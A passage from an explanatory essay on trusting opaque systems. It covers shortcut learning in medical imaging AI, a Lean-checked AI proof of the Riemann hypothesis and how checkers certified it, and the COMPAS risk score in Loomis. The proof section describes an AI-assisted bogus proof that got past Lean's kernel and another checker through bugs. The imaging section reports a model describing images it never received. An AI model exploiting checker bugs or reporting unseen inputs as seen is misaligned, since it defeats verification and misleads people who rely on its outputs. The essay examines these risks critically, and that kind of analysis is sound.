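If a network does use race, hospitals can't easily stop it. The water utility could withhold residents' private messages from its program, but a hospital can't withhold race without withholding the X-ray, because nobody knows which part of the image to remove. Editing the images can weaken the signal, and *Drop the shortcuts* reports that varying the training images made race harder to detect and the results fairer. But a network may still use the weakened signal.

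Hospitals can instead measure how often the network misses disease in each group. If it misses disease more often in Black patients, those patients have a complaint whether or not the network used their race. Someone who thinks using race is wrong even when it harms nobody would still object. But in medicine that objection can't cover every personal characteristic, because some directly affect the risk of disease. A doctor who ignored a patient's sex when considering breast cancer, for example, would be making a mistake.

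### Does removing demographic shortcuts help elsewhere?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether disease detectors rely on race, sex and age. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital to recognise three conditions or the absence of any finding. To measure how much a network had learned about a patient's group, they froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict the group from the numbers inside it. They also measured how much more often the network missed disease in one group than in another. Networks that had learned more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps, which could reach 30 percentage points between age groups.

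Several training methods remove this kind of information. One adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the first network's internal numbers, and trains the first network to make that prediction harder. Methods like this could nearly close the gaps at the home hospital without lowering AUC much. They sometimes caused other problems, such as making the predicted probabilities less reliable for one group than for another.

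The fairer results often did not carry over to other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate at the hospital that supplied their training X-rays were generally more accurate elsewhere too. But in five of 16 combinations of condition and patient group, networks with smaller gaps at the training hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. One network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly cleared ill men and ill women about equally often in California, but in Boston it wrongly cleared ill women 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men.

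Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a network for use elsewhere. On average, the networks that contained the least information about patients' demographic groups had smaller gaps in performance between those groups at new hospitals than the networks with the smallest gaps at the original hospital. So removing demographic shortcuts can make a network fairer elsewhere, but equal results at the original hospital are poor evidence that it has done so. In this case, the information inside a network was a better guide to its fairness at new hospitals.

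The problem has continued in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading model missed disease in women, younger patients and Black patients, and that its gaps between groups were larger than radiologists'. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such differences to the use of one decision threshold, the score above which a model reports disease, for all patients. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group, but it would then be openly using race to correct for a model that may already be using race.

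### Newer models that answer without the image

Many medical AI systems can now read text as well as images, which gives them new shortcuts. A patient's symptoms may legitimately suggest a diagnosis, but the wording of an exam question or the list of possible answers may also reveal it. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of six collections of medical image questions, tests for such clues by hiding the image or part of the text.

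Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested models on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, when guessing would have scored 20%. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, which suggests that the original options had helped it guess. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which was the right response but counted as a failure on the test.

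Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues reported in *Mirage* (March 2026) that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the researchers removed the images from six standard tests. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

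These results show that a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. They are less damaging to the models, because a model that can guess without an image may still use one when it has it, and GPT-5's score rose sharply when it was given the images. The models also often described missing images as if they had received them. When Asadi and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images they had not supplied, its answers often included heart attacks and skin cancer, so a patient whose photo fails to upload could get the same answer.

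### Can trials replace inspection?

Zech and colleagues discovered the drop in Indiana without examining the network's reasoning, which supports Alex John London's case for careful testing over explanation. Trials at many hospitals can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. They can also measure the effect of a signal, such as race, that nobody can locate. But Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test medical AI on outside data.

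Trials need to continue after a hospital starts using a model. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution. The second set covered a longer period and ended 11 months later. The model's AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. Monitoring can detect such a drop only if the hospital learns the correct diagnoses. The hospital may not learn them when a patient the model wrongly cleared goes home and later seeks treatment elsewhere.

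Using data from more hospitals doesn't help if the same shortcut works at all of them. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used NIH test images in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. Of the 2,665 images labelled as showing a collapsed lung, 1,692 also showed a drain. Suppose a model detects 95% of the collapsed lungs with drains and 50% of those without. It would detect about 79% of all the collapsed lungs in these images, and would do about as well at any hospital with a similar mix of patients. But it would miss half of the patients without drains, who most need a diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet.

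The danger of relying on the wrong features is real, but its size varies between models. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network that scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. MedCLIP, the newer model they studied, scored 0.840 and 0.812. They found some signs inside MedCLIP that it was using drains, but the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images they checked by eye, three labelled as having no drain did have one.

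A trial could reveal this shortcut by reporting results separately for patients without drains, but the organisers would first have to suspect that drains matter. Inspection can raise that suspicion, and tests with edited images can then check it. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that alters a finding in a real X-ray so that researchers can see whether a model's other diagnoses change. Its results indicate that leading models that look for several diseases at once may use one condition as a shortcut to diagnosing another.

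Inspection is therefore still useful alongside trials, because it helps people decide which patients to count separately and which images to alter. But a hospital should not skip a trial just because inspection found nothing wrong. The saliency maps for race highlighted no particular part of the X-ray, even though the networks could recognise race almost perfectly.

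## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Neither trials nor inspection could rule out every shortcut in the X-ray models. In mathematics, people can sometimes accept an AI's result with almost no doubt without reading its reasoning. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. The next day, a community of mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct, though nobody had read it through.

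Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, while studying how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which for $s$ greater than 1 is both a sum over all whole numbers and a product over all primes:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and study its zeros, the values of $s$ at which it equals zero. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual formula predicts about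 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a million can't exceed about 550.

By 2004, computers had already located the first ten trillion of these other zeros, and every one had a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians still didn't count the hypothesis as proved, because a pattern can hold in every case checked and fail elsewhere. For example, the prime-counting formula's prediction is too high at a million and at every other value anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first known place where this happens is near $10^{316}$. A proof of the hypothesis covers every zero, including those no one has checked.

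### What Alpöge released

Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note and released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Rubinstein counts about 17 million lines in 175,187 files in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code also proves the same claim for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

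Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the 76,000-line edition and found that it proves exactly the same theorems.

Alpöge's computer-checked proof was correct, but people couldn't read it. On the day of its release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a rival proof that people could read, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their AI coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the draft had in effect assumed its conclusion.

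### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a precise computer language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check them all. People used to write such proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI can now produce formal proofs in days.

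Lean treats a statement as a type of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a program that takes such a pair and returns it with the two parts swapped. Lean checks this proof by confirming that the program always returns the right type of pair. The check doesn't depend on what A and B mean. Longer proofs work the same way but have many more parts.

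Lean's kernel makes this check. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. The rest of Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs, and mistakes there do no harm as long as the kernel catches them. The kernel starts from a few axioms, which it accepts without proof. Most proofs also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems with more than 700 contributors.

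### The four conditions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written by the maintainers of both projects, answers all four for the Riemann proof.

The first item on Buzzard's list is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that, for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, warn that an AI could use the same mistake to produce a certified proof that Fermat's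 theorem is false.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for an expert to check. In ordinary notation, the Lean version is

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

for every complex number $s$. The condition $s\neq1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis long before the proof existed. So nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

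Many theorems are harder to state than the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. That month, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers. Lean code came with 290 of the theorems, and Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of them, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem.

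The code must also compile, which means Lean processes all of it without errors. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a much larger one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof compiled on the day of its release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled them.

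Code that compiles might still prove the wrong statement. A programmer could change what "zeta" means so that a familiar statement becomes trivial, or add an axiom that assumes the result. The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file containing only the correct statement and relying only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland also found that the code uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that its copy of Mathlib matches the official one byte for byte.

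Buzzard's remaining question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. This was a serious possibility in 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual definition, which made it possible to prove anything, including false statements. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made a bogus proof look checked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof.

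For this reason, volunteers exported the proof as plain data, which can't run hidden commands, and gave it to several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. All of them accepted it. One checker, nanoda, needed 28 minutes on a powerful computer, and another, con-leche, needed just over three.

### What people still have to trust

Agreement between checkers is good evidence, but multiplying their error rates can exaggerate its strength. If three checkers each missed one false proof in 100, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same one only once in a million. But the Collatz disproof was built to get past both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, and it did so through unrelated bugs in the two. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its programmers had copied the kernel's method for that type of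 definition. An AI that searches for a proof Lean will accept could find such bugs the way the adversary found KataGo's blind spot, and a checker's record on ordinary proofs would be little help in estimating that risk.

Breitner wrote con-leche to deal with this problem. It comes with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. The guarantee covers every possible input, including inputs designed to make it fail. Testing a Go program or an X-ray model could not provide a guarantee for every input.

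People can still ask who checked the proof about con-leche. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, list this regress among three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. They are right that it never ends in certainty, because at some point someone has to trust a computer's hardware or their own eyes. But for the Riemann proof to be wrong, several separately written programs would all have to fail on it, including two that have been proved not to fail. Human referees offer much weaker protection. Three of the OpenAI papers without Lean code contained a sign error, and OpenAI retracted them.

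### Why the origin of the proof doesn't matter

Nobody has rejected a step in the Riemann proof, whereas the engineers at the water utility rejected their program's reasoning as soon as they learned about R.K.'s initials. The proof is too long for people to survey. At ten seconds a line, reading all 17 million lines would take about 16 years of eight-hour days without a day off. The reasoning is opaque in Humphreys's sense, but anyone can look up any step, and the checkers have checked them all.

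The validity of the finished proof doesn't depend on how Claude found it. Claude's search may have included wild guesses or confused ideas, and Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean code justifies the theorem even if it doesn't faithfully explain how Claude arrived at the proof.

If Nelson, Goldman's confused believer in a theorem, had written down a proof that passed all these checks, everyone could accept his theorem despite his confusion. They would still need to check his next theorem, because one valid proof is no reason to accept his other theorems without proof.

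Unlike a track record, a checked proof directly supports a particular result, even if the program that produced it has been wrong many times before. Just as we can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, we can use Lean to check almost any mathematical statement if someone supplies the proof.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years earlier over the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed that any map that needed five colours and contained one of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five. This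 meant that there could be no smallest map needing five colours, and so no such map at all.

Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and no person could realistically follow the computer's part. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing what mathematicians meant by a proof. A reader can go through a traditional proof and be convinced by the argument itself. Appel and Haken's readers had to rely on a report that a machine had run and given a certain output, which is closer to experimental evidence. Tymoczko compared this to a community of Martians who accept a claim because Simon, a brilliant mathematician, says he has verified it. He allowed that people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but that evidence is about machines and is not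 mathematical.

Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, thinks the controversy brought out a distinction mathematicians usually leave unstated. A proof can show that a conclusion follows without explaining why it holds.

Mathematicians accepted the four color theorem and changed their standards. Klowden and Tao write that the new standards include publishing code that others can run, stating exactly which part of an argument depends on a computer, and adding results that make errors easier to notice. They compare this to the natural sciences, where well-designed experiments count alongside theory. By 2005, Georges Gonthier had produced a complete formal proof of the theorem in another proof assistant, Coq. People could then trust a small checker that many other proofs had tested, instead of a program written for this one problem.

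So Tymoczko was right that the grounds for belief had changed, but that turned out not to be a good reason to withhold belief. The Riemann proof was more strongly certified after one day than the four-colour theorem was in its first few decades. But people understood the four-colour proof better. Appel and Haken could explain their strategy on a blackboard and left only the cases to the machine. When the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, nobody could give a comparable account of it, and Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

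### Does a proof have to be understood?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede consider this lack of understanding a reason to withhold the word "proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs have always been intelligible and shareable, and that a proof needs both qualities to do its job. A mathematician who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but considers doing so basically an appeal to authority.

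A proof checker is an unusual authority because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and anyone who distrusts the existing checkers can write a new one. The Martians couldn't check Simon's claims in either way. Mathematicians also often rely on each other's word, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, when they use results from fields they don't know well. But someone who runs a checker learns only that the theorem is true, while someone who follows a proof can also see why.

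De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had already developed this distinction in *After Math*, which followed OpenAI's announcement of an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. They separate a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use. They grant that a Lean proof "secures certainty", and that intelligible arguments can fail in the opposite way, by offering a grand idea with too little detail to establish the result. Masullo's draft is a worse example, since its nearly one thousand readable pages failed to prove the theorem.

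In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao gives a more detailed account of what is missing. He divides work on a problem into five stages. The first three are generating a proof, verifying it, and explaining it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest the proof and use it in their own work. Finally, it enters the textbooks in its best and most general form, which is often very different from the first proof. Tao thinks this last stage, which he calls canonicalization, is the slowest and most valuable. In his view, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

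*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), published on the day of Alpöge's release, ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and puts the Riemann proof last. Verifying the proof took about a day, but Tao expected people to need some time to digest it.

Tao draws on William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should judge their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". Thurston saw a proof mainly as a way to pass understanding from one person to another. The philosopher Yehuda Rav defended a similar view in 1999 by imagining a machine, Pythiagora, that could answer any properly stated mathematical question. Enayat explains that Rav thought such answers would leave out most of what proofs contain, including methods, constructions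 and links to other problems.

A good reply to all of this is that truth and understanding are separate goods, and people can have one before the other. In 1976, Gary Miller published a test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true. Now that this hypothesis is proved, people can rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Many other results in number theory also assume some form of the hypothesis. Refusing to use the proof until someone can explain it would leave all these results in doubt for no reason.

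Tao suggests that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. This is a good policy for journals, since it would encourage authors to explain their results. But it is a bad rule about what to believe, because someone who refused to believe the Riemann hypothesis until they had heard the talk would be ignoring excellent evidence, much as Jones did when he ignored his parents.

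De Toffoli and Duede could accept most of this reply, since they agree that Lean delivers certainty. But they object that certainty was never the main reason people worked on the problem, and they seem to be right. Almost every number theorist already expected the hypothesis to be true, so confirming it changed few minds. Mathematicians mainly wanted the new mathematics that a proof would require, which remains hard to extract from 17 million lines of code.

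### Whether understanding will follow

The first weeks were more encouraging than critics might have expected. Besides the shorter Lean versions, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working draft of a guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright. McBurnett lists other guides, including a 73-page account that marks the steps it accepts without proof. He also reports that Axiom extended the method to a related hypothesis within ten days, relying on three published theorems it had not formalised. The proof evidently contained ideas that others could reuse, but because Axiom is an AI company, its extension is weak evidence that humans understood them.

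Readers of such guides lose some of the protection that Lean provides, because the checkers verified only the code and not any English description of it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluids doesn't correspond to the written proof that came with it. An AI can change the argument while translating it, and the new version may pass Lean's check even though the original is wrong. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof. The people writing guides to his proof now face it, and readers will have to check those guides as they would any other written mathematics.

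The Riemann hypothesis is also exceptional, because its fame guarantees that people will work hard to understand the proof. DeMillo and Lipton are more worried about ordinary results. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now call OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution", because human attention is limited and nobody can study them all. Probably nobody will write a 265-page guide to most of them.

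Their 1979 thesis no longer describes every case in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Most people who followed the Riemann checks believed the result before anyone had read or criticised the proof. There was still a social process, but it focused on the statement and the checkers. Experts vetted the definition, strangers compared their results, and volunteers wrote new programs. The thesis has become more relevant as a warning about attention, because AI can now produce certified theorems much faster than people can work out which are interesting.

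Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, argues that mathematicians should refuse to use AI at all. He sees a paper as a certificate that its author fully understands some piece of mathematics, and thinks that writing is an essential part of reaching that understanding. On this view, a paper written by a machine is worthless as a certificate even when its theorem is true. This is a serious argument about how to train and reward mathematicians, and grandmasters did have to do some work of their own to learn ideas from AlphaZero's games. But it is no reason to doubt a theorem that already has a checked proof, so someone could want to protect everything Weinreich does and still rely on Miller's test.

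### Could a medical or legal decision have a certificate?

If people could check decisions about patients and defendants the way they check proofs, they could accept those decisions without caring how an AI reached them. They can do this for some narrow questions. A hospital can list drug pairs that are dangerous together, and a simple program can confirm that a prescription contains no pair from the list. If a benefits office pays every household below a fixed income, a program can check each decision against that rule. In both cases, an opaque AI could propose the decision and a small, readable program could check it.

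Some medical conclusions can also be checked without relying on the AI's reasoning. If an AI suggests that a patient has a rare genetic disease, a laboratory can test for it. The test can be wrong, so it gives less certainty than a proof checked in Lean. Many decisions have no such test. For example, a doctor who chooses between two treatments can't give the same patient both and compare the results.

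The main obstacle is Buzzard's question about the statement. Mathematicians had agreed on the exact wording of the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved, but nobody has a comparable formula for "appropriate care" or "a reasonable sentence". Bastounis and colleagues show that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity even in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than problems already known to be beyond any computer. This result concerns the worst case, and experts did settle the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis. But those experts wanted to remove every ambiguity, whereas lawmakers often leave words like "reasonable" vague on purpose so that judges can deal with situations nobody foresaw.

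The pneumonia model from the 1990s shows how a certificate could mislead. A computer could prove that the model had calculated a patient's risk exactly as its rules required, and even that asthmatics in the old records had died less often than other patients. Both statements would be true, but doctors needed to know what would happen to asthmatics at home. Like the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proven statements would be easy to mistake for the right one. No amount of checking within the computer would reveal the difference, because it depends on what happens in hospitals.

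Disputed facts cause a similar problem. Lean starts from axioms that nearly all mathematicians accept, but a legal argument starts from claims that the two sides dispute. Suppose a benefits office's program rejects a woman's application because its records list her lodger as her partner, which puts their combined income above the limit. A certificate could show that the program applied the rule correctly to those records. She would still need a way to show that the man is only her lodger, or to argue that the rule shouldn't count his income.

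## A prison sentence informed by a secret risk score

Like the benefits applicant with the lodger, a defendant who faces prison needs a chance to dispute the information in his records. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a company limited that chance by keeping its risk-scoring method a trade secret.

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had only driven it afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the shooting charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them when sentencing him. The judge did, because he found the prosecution's account more convincing.

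The judge also had a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a new violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and gave him six years in prison and five under supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

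### What Loomis could not dispute

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treats its formula as a trade secret. Loomis could see 21 of the questions and answers behind his scores, which listed 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answers, but he could not see how COMPAS weighed them. If it gave an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction as much weight as a conviction, for example, he had no way to find out and object.

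Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, that the scores described a group and not him, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account. He said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it gave men and women the same test and then compared each offender with others of the same sex.

All seven justices ruled against him. They held that Loomis could check his answers and argue that other evidence showed his scores to be wrong, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. But they limited what judges may do with the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report that includes COMPAS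 scores must now carry these warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on people in Wisconsin.
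- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns to doubt the score, but not how much, or whether it is more likely to be too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. She said the court was wrong to refuse Northpointe's offer to file a brief, because "the court needed all the help it could get."

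Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction is hard to apply. The trial judge later said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this. If so, the scores did not affect his sentence. A score can be useful only when a judge's other reasons would support several sentences and the score helps him choose among them. In those cases the defendant has the most reason to ask how COMPAS produced it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

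### How accurate is COMPAS?

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. The 400 participants, recruited online, read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would be arrested again within two years. On the same 1,000 defendants, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and the average participant about 62%. When twenty participants voted on each defendant, the majority was right 67% of the time. About 45% of defendants in the full set of records were arrested again, so someone who predicted no rearrests would have been right about 55% of the time.

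Dressel and Farid also built a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it was right about 67% of the time. They wrote that COMPAS used 137 features, but its makers replied that the risk score used only six. Outsiders could get the number of features wrong because the company had never published COMPAS's formula.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such feedback, so the newer experiments are probably closer to their situation. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these findings, though both groups agreed that people and algorithms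 make many mistakes.

A statistical formula may well predict better than a judge, but that does not justify keeping it secret. On the Florida data, a rule that fits on an index card predicted as well as COMPAS. If that is also true in Wisconsin, the secrecy made it harder for Loomis to defend himself and did not make the predictions more accurate. London's argument for accepting opaque medical programs depends on their being more accurate than readable ones, and nobody has shown that COMPAS is more accurate than a readable rule.

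Accuracy figures can also hide how the errors fall. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among Broward County defendants whom police did not arrest again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Both claims can be true. Let $p$ be the share of a group who are arrested again, $t$ the share of those people whom the program had rated high risk, and $v$ the share of people rated high risk who are arrested again. Then the share of people rated high risk among those who stay out of trouble is

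$$\text{false alarms}=t\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}$$

Suppose that $t$ and $v$ are both 60% for everyone. The false alarm rate is then 40% for a group in which half the people are arrested again, but about 27% for a group in which 40% are. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that an imperfect program cannot have equal values of all three measures for groups with different arrest rates. Arrest rates are also a doubtful measure of crime, because police arrest more people where they patrol more.

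### A correct forecast is not a correct sentence

A judge could not determine a sentence from a forecast alone, even a perfect one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed four purposes of sentencing: deterring other people, reforming the offender, punishing him as he deserves, and separating him from the public. COMPAS's forecast is relevant to reform and separation, but not to how much punishment someone deserves, and the court called it a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

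The purposes of a sentence can even conflict. Suppose two brothers, aged 19 and 45, break into a shop together. The younger brother will probably get the higher risk score, because young people are more likely to be arrested again. But many judges would consider him less to blame, since he is immature and followed his older brother. A judge who gave him the longer sentence would be acting on a correct prediction but punishing the less blameworthy brother more. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections acknowledges a similar oddity in COMPAS, which will give a medium or high violence score to someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has done badly under supervision, even if he has never committed a violent offence.

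Even a judge who cared only about protecting the public would need to know how much prison would change an offender's risk of committing new crimes, and COMPAS does not estimate that. Doctors had the same problem with the pneumonia model. Prison may raise the risk for some people. The American Bar Association has warned that putting low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones may make the low-risk offenders more likely to commit new crimes.

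### Group statistics and the prison yard

Loomis's complaint about group data raises the older question of whether group statistics should be used to judge an individual. A defence expert compared COMPAS to car insurance, which insurers price by how often similar drivers crash. Northpointe says in its guide that risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. But a doctor who tells a patient that his operation has a 2% risk is also describing a group, and people generally accept this. Courts have objected to such figures mainly when they are the only evidence against somebody.

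In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road in Massachusetts at about one in the morning, and she could not say whose bus it was. Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street. The state's highest court ruled against her because a private or chartered bus could have been there. It accepted that the mathematical chances perhaps favoured her claim somewhat, but held that this was not enough. The Blue Bus puzzle, with its invented figure of 80%, is based on this case.

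In 1979 the legal scholar Charles Nesson described a criminal version. Philosophers now usually tell it with larger numbers, such as a hundred prisoners exercising in a yard. Ninety-nine attack a guard, and one runs away and hides. A camera records this, but the picture is too blurred to show anyone's face. Prosecutors pick one of the hundred at random and charge him. With no other evidence, there is a 99% chance he is guilty.

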